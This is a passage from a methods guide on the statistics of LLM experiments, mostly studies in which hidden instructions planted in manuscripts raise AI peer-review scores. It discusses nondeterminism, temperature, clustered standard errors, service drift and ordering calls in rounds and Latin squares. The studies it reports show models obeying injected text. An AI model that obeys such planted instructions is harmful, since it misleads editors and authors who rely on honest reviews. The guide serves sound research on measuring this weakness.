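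The exception is when the experimenter's own settings cause the failure. With a limit of 500 tokens (word fragments) per answer, Huang and Zhou could not read the model GPT-oss-120B's scores for any of the 232 papers when it rated five at once. They raised the limit to 2,000 and reran that whole condition, which is the right remedy. With Llama 3.3 70B, the lower limit had spoiled only some of the answers, and they reran only the 17 groups of papers with missing scores, so that cell mixes answers given under two limits. A pilot run in every cell would have revealed the problem earlier.

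Finally, an experiment's report should give the number of usable runs for every cell, since readers can't easily recover it from percentages. In the follow-up by Li and colleagues, the percentages fit a total of 79 papers in every row except the one for seven repetitions, where they fit 73. Six reviews seem to be missing from that condition, and the table includes no explanation.

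## Separating repeated runs from different inputs

Choi and colleagues ran each condition 30 times on the same manuscript. These runs show how much the model's answer varies for that manuscript, but no number of runs would show how the model would treat another one. In an experiment with several inputs, results vary both between runs and between inputs. The analysis has to separate the two because extra runs reduce only the uncertainty caused by variation between runs.

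### Why identical calls give different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls this draw: at 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, at lower values it favors the most likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. One different token near the beginning of a review can change everything after it.

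Some of this variation remains even at temperature 0. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He traces it to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can change the rounding in an experimenter's run. He argues that the common explanation, that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, because a server that gets exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers.

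He asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When he replaced the server's routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines are slower (in a separate test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42, even after some tuning), and customers of a commercial API can't install them.

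These rounding errors matter most when the model gives its top options similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran four small open models repeatedly while changing the other requests in the batch, and measured how much the token probabilities moved. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 moved much less. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accordingly treats temperature 0 as a way to greatly reduce variation, with what remains confined to items where two options are almost equally likely. Borderline manuscripts are probably among those items.

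The temperature setting has no effect on some models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam, requested temperature 0 on every call. But according to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting without an error message but doesn't apply it. The author sent that model the same question twice and got the same correct answer with two different derivations. Researchers who plan to report "temperature 0" should first repeat a call in this way.

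### When runs are not independent

Extra runs help only if each one is a new draw. Some software that sits between the experimenter and the provider caches answers, meaning that it stores them and returns the stored copy when the same request comes again. Thirty runs are then thirty copies of one answer. (Many providers also cache their processing of the prompt. That is harmless here, because the model still generates a new answer.)

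To check whether repeated runs came from a cache, the experimenter should compare the full texts, because a model can easily give the same score each time while writing a different review. Claude 3 Haiku gave a score of 4 in every control run of the medical experiment, but that standard deviation of zero is not enough to diagnose a cache. At a normal temperature, two long reviews that match word for word almost certainly come from a cache or a fixed seed.

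Runs in one conversation are not independent either, because the earlier answers are part of the model's input. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) tested a mild form of this by feeding each answer into the next prompt. At temperature 0.7, the average word overlap between answers rose from 0.52 to 0.71 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.47 to 0.63 for a small Llama model, on a scale where 1 means the same set of words. An experimenter who reuses a conversation will therefore tend to underestimate how much the model varies. The memory features of chat websites can have the same effect, so they should be turned off.

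A seed is the number that starts a random generator, and the same seed produces the same draws. If the experimenter sends the same seed with every run and the service uses it, the runs will be nearly identical. It is better to give each run its own seed and record it.

Partial dependence also does a lot of damage. If the scores of any two runs in a cell have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of *r* runs is

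(σ²/*r*) × [1 + (*r* − 1)ρ],

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. With 30 runs and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor in square brackets is 3.9, so the 30 runs are worth about eight independent ones.

### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get more precise results, unless the low temperature is itself what the experimenter wants to study. A low temperature makes runs more alike, but it also changes the model's behavior and may only move the noise to where the experimenter can't average it out.

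His example carries over to manuscripts. Suppose that a model answers "accept" or "reject", and that at temperature 1 its probability of accepting is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across manuscripts. These probabilities have a variance of 1/12. The random draws add 1/6 on average, so a single run per manuscript has a total variance of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always accepts a manuscript whose probability was above one half and always rejects the others. The draws then add nothing, but the variance between manuscripts triples to 1/4, so the total for a single run is unchanged. Averaging many runs per manuscript would reduce the total towards 1/12 at temperature 1, but would not reduce it at temperature 0.

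Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern in real data. On CRUXEval, a code benchmark, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from repeated runs when the temperature was 0.8, but from the choice of questions when it was 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also bias the result. If the manuscripts' acceptance probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average acceptance rate at temperature 1 is two thirds. At temperature 0 it is three quarters, because three quarters of the manuscripts have a probability above one half. The bias can be much larger for the estimated effect of a manipulation. If the model accepts a manuscript 10% of the time without a hidden instruction and 45% of the time with it, the model rejects both versions at temperature 0, and the effect seems to be zero.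 If the instruction instead raised the rate from 45% to 55%, the effect would seem to be 100 percentage points.

For one-word answers, Miller suggests a better method, which is to use an API that reports token probabilities and record the probability of "accept" directly. This needs no repeated runs, because the probability changes between runs only by the small rounding shifts that Fu and colleagues measured. The method doesn't work if the model writes a review before its verdict, because the probability then depends on the review, so the experimenter has to keep the normal temperature and average over runs.

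### The variance of an average effect

Suppose an experiment has *m* base inputs, each with a control version and a manipulated version, and *r* runs of each version. That makes 2*mr* calls. The experimenter averages the runs of each version, subtracts the control average from the manipulated average for each base input, and averages these *m* differences.

The precision of the result depends on two spreads. The first, σ, is the standard deviation of scores over repeated runs of one version. The second, τ, describes how much the true effect varies from input to input. The true effect on an input is the difference that the experimenter would find with endless runs of both versions, and τ is the standard deviation of these true effects among inputs of the kind under study. The variance of the estimated average effect is

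τ²/*m* + 2σ²/(*m*·*r*),

and its standard error is the square root of that.

For one input, the average of *r* runs has variance σ²/*r*, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/*r*. The true effect also varies between inputs, which adds τ². Averaging over *m* independent inputs divides the sum by *m*, giving (τ² + 2σ²/*r*)/*m*. This formula assumes independent runs and the same σ for both versions. If σ differs between versions, the sum of their two variances replaces 2σ². The quality of the papers doesn't appear in the formula because a weak paper scores low in both versions, and the subtraction removes this.

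The number of runs appears only under σ². These figures are for four base inputs, with invented values of 0.5 points for both σ and τ:

| Runs per version | τ²/*m* | 2σ²/(*m*·*r*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.0625 | 0.0042 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 0.0625 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |

Going from 30 to 300 runs raises the number of calls from 240 to 2,400 but hardly reduces the standard error, which can't fall below 0.25 with these four inputs. Using forty inputs with three runs per version would also take 240 calls and would reduce the standard error to 0.10.

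Two models' scores can differ by chance even when there is no randomness in their answers. Sida Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and always repeat the same answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second isn't reliably better, because the number right out of 100 such questions has a standard deviation of about 5 depending on which questions are in the test.

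Whether τ or σ matters more varies a lot between experiments. Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that run-to-run noise was typically larger than noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the runs. Averaging several runs is well worth doing in such cases. But the outcomes were all scored right or wrong, and the models tended to do badly on the same questions.

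Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, found the opposite when they tested four models on the same reading questions in several languages. A model's score varied between languages with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points, while rerunning the test in one language typically moved the score by less than one point. The gap between two of the models, Clarus-7B and TowerInstruct-7B, was 20.4 points in Hindi and 6.4 points in the other direction in German. Someone who had tested only Hindi, with any number of runs, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about German. (Each score here is already an average over many questions, which is partly why rerunning changed it so little.)

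There are signs of such variation in the medical data too. Tomazini and colleagues found that GPT-4 changed its verdict on 83 of 90 cardiology manuscripts but only 66 of 90 in critical care. Their design, with 180 manuscripts and one run per condition, is almost the reverse of Choi and colleagues'. With one run per version, the spread of the differences across manuscripts includes both τ and σ, so a standard error based on it is correct. Measuring how much of the spread comes from each requires at least two runs of each version.

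### Pseudoreplication and clustered standard errors

Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one thing as independent samples. In the invented example with 30 runs, an analyst who considers only run-to-run variation will leave out τ²/*m* and report a standard error of 0.06. The correct standard error for a claim about inputs in general is 0.26.

The same mistake is common in benchmarks that ask several questions about one text, because a model that misreads the text may get all of them wrong. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. Miller calculates it by adding an extra amount to the ordinary squared standard error:

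SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*).

Here *n* is the number of scores, *s̄* is their mean, and the sum runs over all pairs of different scores *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, most of the products in the sum are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If they are identical, each cluster counts as about one observation.

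Miller calculated both versions from the results of Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision. For DROP, this is 9,622 / 3.05², or about 1,030. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions provide about as much precision as 700 independent ones. For RACE-H, which has three or four questions per text, the correction makes little difference.

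In an experiment with repeated runs, each base input is a cluster. If every version has the same number of runs, researchers can account for this clustering more simply by averaging each version's runs, so that each base input contributes a single difference, and analyzing those differences. Miller recommends this for repeated answers and warns against pooling all the answers in one calculation.

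Averaging first is also safer when there are few inputs. With four base inputs, the clustered formula for differences gives a standard error about 13% smaller than the ordinary formula gives for the four averages. The right multiplier for a 95% confidence interval with four values is 3.18, but analysts tend to multiply a clustered standard error by 1.96.

### Four versions of one paper

Choi and colleagues used four manuscript versions of one urology paper. Under the neutral prompt, the hidden instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score from 2.50 (standard deviation 0.50) to 5.00 (standard deviation zero). Counting all 120 runs in each condition as independent gives a standard error of about 0.046 for the difference, and a *t* statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 55.

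The control figures would fit if Gemini always gave two of the versions a 2 and the other two a 3, in which case all the variation is between versions. They would fit equally well if it gave every version a 2 in half of the runs and a 3 in the other half, in which case all the variation is between runs. The published averages can't distinguish these cases, but the raw scores would.

In the first case, the four versions have differences of 3, 3, 2 and 2 points. Their mean is 2.5 and standard deviation 0.577, so the standard error is 0.577 / √4 = 0.289 and *t* is 2.5 / 0.289 = 8.7. With 3 degrees of freedom, the *P* value is about .003. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 3.4 points, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 when every run counts as independent. The effect is still significant, but its size is much less certain.

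Even the *P* value of .003 assumes that such differences follow a normal distribution, and four values are too few to check this. A sign-flip test does not need this assumption. If the instruction had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of signs would be equally likely. All four differences are positive, and the only other pattern as extreme is all four negative. The two-sided *P* value is therefore 2/16 = .125, the lowest this test can give with four inputs.

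Claude 3 Haiku's results show a deeper problem with this reanalysis. Its control scores were all 4, and its scores with the instruction are consistent with 119 fives and one four, so three of its differences must be 1 and the other 0.97. That gives a *t* of 119 and a *P* value of about one in a million. But the four differences are so similar at least partly because the versions share a topic, a style and most of their sentences. For a claim about papers in general, they count as one paper, so *m* is 1 and τ cannot be estimated. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they list their reliance on one specialty and one team as a limitation.

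The analysis is defensible if the claim is only that this instruction raised the scores that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave to these four texts in May 2025. The variation between papers is then irrelevant, so the τ² term drops out and the runs are the right unit. A *t* of about 55 is an appropriate summary if the runs were independent. Wang likewise says that run-to-run noise is all we need if we care only about a particular set of questions, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public.

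A single document can also be enough to show that a weakness exists. Wang remarks that nobody would complain about a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. Similarly, showing that a hidden instruction can reverse a model's review takes only one manuscript, with enough runs to rule out chance. Choi and colleagues clearly showed this for their three models, but they did not show that another paper's score would also rise by about 2.5 points.

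### Fixed or random inputs

Psychologists have argued about this since Herbert Clark's 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his main example, which goes back to Coleman in 1964. Suppose people are equally good at a task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs. Both results will hold up with new participants if the word lists stay the same, because one list has easy nouns by chance and the other has easy verbs. But neither result supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Both experimenters treated their words as fixed, as if no other words mattered, when they should have treated them as a random sample.

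Ball and colleagues showed how easily this happens with GPT-4. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words made up of "mango" and "peach". It was right on 48.2% of 500 random lists, which gives the usual margin of error of about 4 points. With "airedale" and "aspidistra" in place of the fruits, its accuracy was 29.6%. When they went back to the fruits and put the list before the question, it was 76.2%. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the statistical lesson still applies. The margin of 4 points covered only the choice of lists, so if they had stopped after the first wording, the result would have been badly misleading about counting in general.

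In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson used simulations to measure how often these tests produced false positives. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the participants or only the words as a random sample did so at least ten times as often as intended, so a nominal 5% rate would become 50% or more. They also found that Clark's corrected tests were very conservative when the words differed little from one another, so researchers using them could easily miss a real effect.

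Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected to how researchers had applied Clark's critique. According to Schuurman's (2011) slides summarizing the argument, the correction assumes that the words in each condition are separate random samples. Researchers often match the words across conditions instead, or rotate them so that each word appears in every condition. If they do this carefully, differences in word difficulty mostly cancel, and the ordinary test across participants is enough.

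Experiments on hidden instructions match their inputs as closely as possible, since the control and manipulated versions come from the same paper, so the objection partly applies to them. Matching cancels differences in how well the papers score without the instruction, but not differences in how strongly the instruction works on each paper, which τ measures. An experimenter who wants to generalize to other papers still has to treat the tested papers as random.

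Tal Yarkoni's *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) takes Clark's point much further. He argues in the abstract, quoted in the blog post *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, that a statistical test supports a verbal claim only if both refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations, and that most tests in psychology fail this condition. The claim "hidden instructions sway AI reviewers" covers many possible papers, wordings, positions and models. Tomazini and colleagues sampled manuscripts, but they used one wording for each direction and always put it between the abstract and the introduction, so by Yarkoni's standard, 180 manuscripts don't justify the general claim either.

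No experimenter can sample everything, so this standard, taken literally, would rule out nearly every general claim. A more practical response is to vary the things likely to matter most and state the rest as part of the claim. Tomazini and colleagues' claim would then be about these sentences, in this position, in recent manuscripts on critical care and cardiology. Even "recent manuscripts" is a generous description, because the study used the latest preprints and a convenience selection of journal articles. Miller's formulas similarly depend on the assumption that a benchmark's questions come from an infinite, unseen population. How well the results apply to new manuscripts depends on how closely those manuscripts resemble the old ones, which a standard error doesn't measure.

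In psychology, the participants are normally a random sample as well. Runs of a language model don't play the same role, because 30 runs of one model are more like one reviewer who reads the same paper 30 times, forgetting it after each reading, than like 30 reviewers. The closest equivalent to participants would be the models, and most experiments have only three or four, chosen because many people use them. That is too few to estimate how much models differ in general, so it makes sense to treat the models as fixed and report each one separately, as Tomazini and colleagues did.

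## Ordering the runs so that drift does not pass for an effect

The calculations for repeated runs assume that a service answers the same way throughout an experiment. If the service changes partway through, and most runs of one condition come before the change and most runs of another after it, the change will look like an effect of the condition. Drift is any change over time in how a service answers the same request, whether a trend, a jump or a cycle. Experimenters usually can't prevent drift, but they can order their calls to spread it almost evenly over the conditions.

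### Evidence of drift

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications*, tested the assumption by sending one multiple-choice physics question to a dated snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.632 and the standard deviation was 0.26.

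Tschisgale and Wulff found no trend over the three months. But when they averaged each set of ten runs and searched the averages for regular cycles, six cycles passed their significance test, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance of the averages and moved the score by up to 0.139 from lowest to highest point. The researchers suspect that providers save computing power when their servers are busy, which would make quality vary with the working day and week.

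The evidence for these cycles is weak. The test compared each of about 88 frequencies with its own threshold, which noise alone exceeds 5% of the time, so about four should pass by chance. Six passed, accounting for an average of 3.4% of the variance each, so four false ones would account for about 14%. The ten-run averages also vary barely more than they would without drift. Run-to-run noise alone would give them a variance of 0.26²/10 = 0.0068, and the published figures imply a total variance of about 0.0069.

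There was no peak at 24 hours either. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends, which should produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours. They found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours. A small cycle could still be present, but a convincing test would fix the periods in advance and look for them in new data from more than one question and more than one model.

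Some evidence suggests that busy servers do not lower the quality of a model's work. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 analyze particle physics data on five days that included a weekend. The model answered faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but its work was about as good as on the other days. The researchers made only about 16 runs per day, so they would have missed a small difference.

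For newer models, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred short tests on 16 models, most of them daily, from 17 to 31 August 2026. The ranking changed from day to day. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost on 23 and 26 August. But their average scores were only one percentage point apart (73% and 72%), and chance alone can give a daily score of this kind a standard deviation of up to about 4 points. Each test ran at most once a day, so nobody can separate drift from ordinary variation. An earlier trial run is more suggestive of drift. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release.

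Anthropic reported in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that three faults in the systems that run its models lowered the quality of some answers in August and September 2025. One fault sent some ordinary requests to servers meant for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change on 29 August. If a misrouted request lowered a review score by one point (an invented figure), the average score would have dropped by 0.008 points at first and by 0.16 in that hour.

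Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a notice about a fault in Claude Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August. If somebody had run the control version on the morning of 25 August and the manipulated version the next day, the fault could have affected only the manipulated version.

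Anthropic denies the kind of drift that Tschisgale and Wulff suspect, saying "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." But this covers only Anthropic's models, and Tschisgale and Wulff tested one of OpenAI's. Sudden faults are at least as troublesome for experimenters as a daily pattern, because experimenters cannot plan around them.

Products built on a model can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026, including a lower default for how long the model reasons. The changes took effect on different dates, affected different users and did not involve Anthropic's API. APIs can have problems too. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* announced an investigation into degraded performance in three API services,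 without yet naming a cause.

### How drift becomes a significant result

Suppose that the cycles in GPT-4o's scores are real and have the full range of 0.139. An experimenter happens to run the control version at the lowest point and the manipulated version at the highest, 30 times each. The standard error of the difference is

0.26 × √(2/30) = 0.067,

so *t* is 0.139 / 0.067 = 2.1 and the *P* value is about .04, although the manipulation does nothing. With 100 runs each, the standard error is 0.037, *t* is 3.8 and the *P* value is about .0002. More runs make the false effect more convincing because they reduce only the random error. An API can return 100 answers within minutes, so a whole batch fits easily into one peak or trough.

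This is the worst case for a cycle of that size, and most pairs of batches would differ by less. But the same calculation applies to any drift, and the experimenter can't tell from the two sets of scores whether the manipulation or the service caused the difference.

### Batches, shuffling and rounds

The same experiment can run in several orders. Take the four combinations of two prompts and two versions of a manuscript:

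- A: neutral prompt, control version
- B: neutral prompt, manipulated version
- C: strict prompt, control version
- D: strict prompt, manipulated version

Each of the four conditions gets 30 runs, for 120 calls in total. Suppose the service's scores on a five-point scale rise steadily by 0.4 points over the 120 calls, whatever the condition.

The simplest order is all 30 runs of A, then all of B, then C, then D. The middle of the D batch comes 90 calls after the middle of the A batch, so a drift of 0.4 points over the 120 calls separates A and D by 90/120 × 0.4 = 0.3 points, even if the conditions have no effect. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, this difference is significant (*P* is about .02). The study by Tomazini and colleagues also ran its conditions in a fixed sequence, so it too risks mistaking drift for an effect.

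The order of the batches determines which effect the drift imitates. In the order A, B, C, D, drift adds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points. The manipulation then appears to raise scores by 0.1 points and the strict prompt by 0.2. The estimated interaction is still correct, because drift adds 0.1 points to the manipulation's effect under both prompts. If the last two batches swap places, the estimate of the manipulation's main effect is correct, but the interaction is off by 0.2 points.

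Full randomization is the standard remedy. The experimenter lists 30 copies of each letter, shuffles the list by computer, and sends the calls in that order. This favours no condition on average, although in any one shuffle some conditions will come a little later than others. In this example, the resulting difference between two conditions is typically about 0.03 points in either direction. The usual tests remain valid because the shuffle turns the drift into extra variation within each condition, which the standard error already includes.

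Running the conditions in rounds works better against slow changes. The experimenter runs 30 rounds, which statisticians call blocks, and each round calls each of the four conditions once. If every round follows the order A, B, C, D, then condition D always comes three calls after A, so the drift separates them by 3/120 × 0.4 = 0.01 points.

Rounds also limit the error from a sudden jump. If the service starts scoring 0.4 points higher from one call to the next, the jump can separate the conditions only in the round where it occurs. With 30 rounds, this changes the difference between condition means by at most 0.4/30 ≈ 0.013 points. The same limit applies to any one-directional change totalling 0.4 points, however it is spread over the runs. In sequential batches, a jump halfway through would separate A and B from C and D by the full 0.4 points.

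### Rotating the order

A fixed order within rounds is almost harmless if a round takes a few seconds, but not if it takes a day. Someone testing a chat website by hand might run A at nine in the morning, B at noon, C at three and D at six, every day for a month. Any daily cycle then becomes a constant difference between the conditions, and adding more rounds does not reduce it.

The remedy is to shift the order from round to round, so that each condition takes each position equally often. For four conditions, four rounds are enough:

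| Round | First call | Second call | Third call | Fourth call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

This arrangement is a Latin square, in which every letter appears once in each row and once in each column. A steady trend cancels exactly over the four rounds because each condition's positions add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. In the chat website example, 28 days of rotation would also put every condition in every time slot exactly once on each day of the week.

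Thirty is not a multiple of four, so 30 rounds contain seven complete squares and two rounds left over. If the experimenter simply starts the square again, the last two rounds are A, B, C, D and B, C, D, A. Condition D is in positions 4 and 3, which add up to 7, and B is in positions 2 and 1, which add up to 3. Averaged over 30 runs, D therefore comes 4/30 of a call later than B, and the drift separates them by

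4/30 × 0.4/120 = 0.0004 points.

That difference is too small to worry about, but the experimenter can remove it by running 28 or 32 rounds, or by running the last two rounds in the orders A, B, C, D and D, C, B, A.

The table shows the false difference that the steady rise of 0.4 points causes between two conditions under each schedule:

| Order of the 120 calls | False difference between two conditions |
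|---|---|
| Sequential batches | Up to 0.3 points |
| Fully random | Zero on average, typically 0.03 either way |
| Rounds in a fixed order | Up to 0.01 |
| Rounds, each in a new random order | Zero on average, typically 0.001 either way |
| Rotated rounds, 30 in all | Up to 0.0004 |
| Rotated rounds, a multiple of four | Zero |

Running the conditions in rounds instead of batches removes nearly all of the problem of drift, whatever the order within each round. Rotating that order matters mainly when rounds are slow. A regular rotation could in theory coincide with some cycle in the service, so before each set of four rounds the experimenter can randomly assign the labels A, B, C and D to the conditions and then shuffle the four rows. The result is still a Latin square, so steady trends still cancel.

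When an experiment has many base inputs, a single round may take hours, so the order of calls within the round also matters. With 40 manuscripts in two versions each, a round has 80 calls. It is best to run the two versions of each manuscript back to back, toss a coin for which goes first, and shuffle the order of the manuscripts. The two calls being compared are then made seconds apart.

### When one call affects the next

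The simple rotation above has a flaw that matters in some experiments. Within its rounds, B comes directly after A three times, but A never comes directly after B. If an answer can influence the next one, B gets most of A's influence and A gets none of B's. A different Latin square, known as a Williams design, prevents this imbalance:

| Round | First call | Second call | Third call | Fourth call |
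|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this design, every condition directly follows every other condition exactly once. Researchers often need such orders with human participants because people remember the previous task. With a language model, the orders matter only if calls share a conversation or a memory feature.

Even with a shared conversation, such a square does not solve the whole problem. *AMEL* tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments and meals, both in new conversations and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. A history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average. (The paper describes this as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, although by its own definition the negative average would mean the opposite.)

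The shift was as large after five earlier verdicts as after fifty, and the position of the one-sided verdicts in a long conversation made no difference. The influence therefore extends beyond the immediately preceding call, which is all that a Williams design balances. Even an equal mix of earlier verdicts moved the models towards "no". *AMEL* recommends starting a new conversation for each item, which removes the cause and is simpler than any ordering scheme.

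### Randomized pairs and an exact test

Random assignment also gives the experimenter a basis for the statistical test. For example, Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, had two OpenAI models turn short descriptions of psychological theories into small programs. The descriptions came in two formats, connected prose and labelled instructions, with the same key phrases in both. The experiment tested whether the two models' programs would resemble each other more with the labelled format.

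The design has 16 pairs of slots. Each slot holds ten calls, one for each combination of two models and five theories, for a total of 16 × 2 × 10 = 320 calls. Digits of a public random number decided, with equal probability, which slot in each pair got the labelled format and which got prose. The US standards institute NIST published the number after Panossian had sealed the plan, so nobody could choose a convenient assignment. The same number determined the order of the calls.

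The test is a sign-flip test, like the one for the four versions of the urology paper, but here the coin tosses guarantee that every pattern of signs is equally likely if the format makes no difference. In that case, a different toss would only have swapped the two labels in a pair, which reverses the sign of that pair's difference. The 16 pairs have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible assignments, and the one-sided *P* value is the share of them in which the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

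The test remains valid even if the service is unstable. If the service had got worse halfway through, some slots would have contained worse programs, but the coin toss would still have decided which format each slot used. With 16 pairs, the smallest possible *P* value is 1/65,536, and even with five pairs it is 1/32, or about .03. However, the sample size is 16 rather than 320, because the ten calls in a slot share one coin toss.

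Panossian's hypothesis failed, with 89 of 108 preregistered checks negative. In one of 20 tests, the programs were clearly more similar with the labelled format. Only 82 of the 65,536 assignments gave a difference as large as the one observed (*P* = .001). When the same programs were scored a second way, 1,866 assignments gave a difference as large as the one observed (*P* = .03), and the effect fell below the preregistered minimum.

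Panossian also checked for drift by correlating the results with each call's position in the sequence. The largest correlation was 0.057. With 320 calls, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√320 = 0.056, so this is no sign of drift. The program sent all the calls within 492 seconds, which left little time for slow drift, but the results therefore describe the service during only eight minutes of one day.

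### Parallel calls and rate limits

Panossian's program kept eight calls in progress at a time. Parallel calls save a lot of time but make the run order less clear, because a long answer may arrive after shorter ones requested later. The easiest solution is to send one whole round at once, wait for all its answers, and then send the next. All the conditions in a round then run at nearly the same moment, so their order within the round hardly matters.

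Providers set different limits on how many requests a customer can send per minute or per day, so it is better to give each provider its own queue of complete rounds. Each comparison between control and manipulated versions then stays within one provider and one round, however fast that provider is. If all the calls share a single queue, a slow provider can hold up the others. If each provider has its own queue but the calls are batched by condition, one provider may finish the whole experiment while another is still on its first condition.

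Rotating the order of conditions removes drift that they share, but conditions at different companies mostly share none. A fault at Anthropic doesn't affect Google's models, so it won't cancel out when the two are compared. Starting all the providers at the same time still makes sense, but it doesn't protect the comparison from such faults.

Quotas can also end an experiment early. In *AMEL*, most models completed 8,190 calls, but daily limits stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,470 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 990. If the runs are made in complete rounds, such an interruption reduces precision but leaves the number of runs per condition differing by at most one. The last conditions would have no runs if the conditions were run in sequential batches.

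### Recording times and versions

With each answer, the program should save the call's planned position, the times of the request and the answer, the platform, the model name in the request and the version that the service reports. The last two can differ. In *AMEL*, the name "gpt-4.1-nano" led to a snapshot from 14 April 2025, and the general name "deepseek-chat" led to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the calls ran in March 2026, but the published version records date from 26 May, so readers can't be certain which versions answered in March.

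One name can also cover two versions at the same time. OpenAI kept the July version of GPT-5.6 in some of its products after releasing an August version, so a model name and test date may not identify the model. Faults can also differ by platform. The routing fault in Claude Sonnet 4 affected up to 16% of requests overall in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

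Each planned call also needs its own identifier. During *AMEL*'s run of Qwen3 30B, the disk filled up, and a mistake in restarting the program produced 2,186 duplicate rows. Keeping the first copy of each made the model's result non-significant, while keeping the last copy or a random one made it significant. Writing down a rule beforehand, such as "the first completed answer counts", avoids having to choose which copy to keep after seeing the results.

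A version label doesn't reveal faults. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, kept its name throughout August 2025 despite faults that month. One way to look for faults is to have the program repeat a fixed request, called a reference prompt, in every round. The prompt should be one the model accepts about half the time, because a prompt that always gets the same verdict may not show a change.

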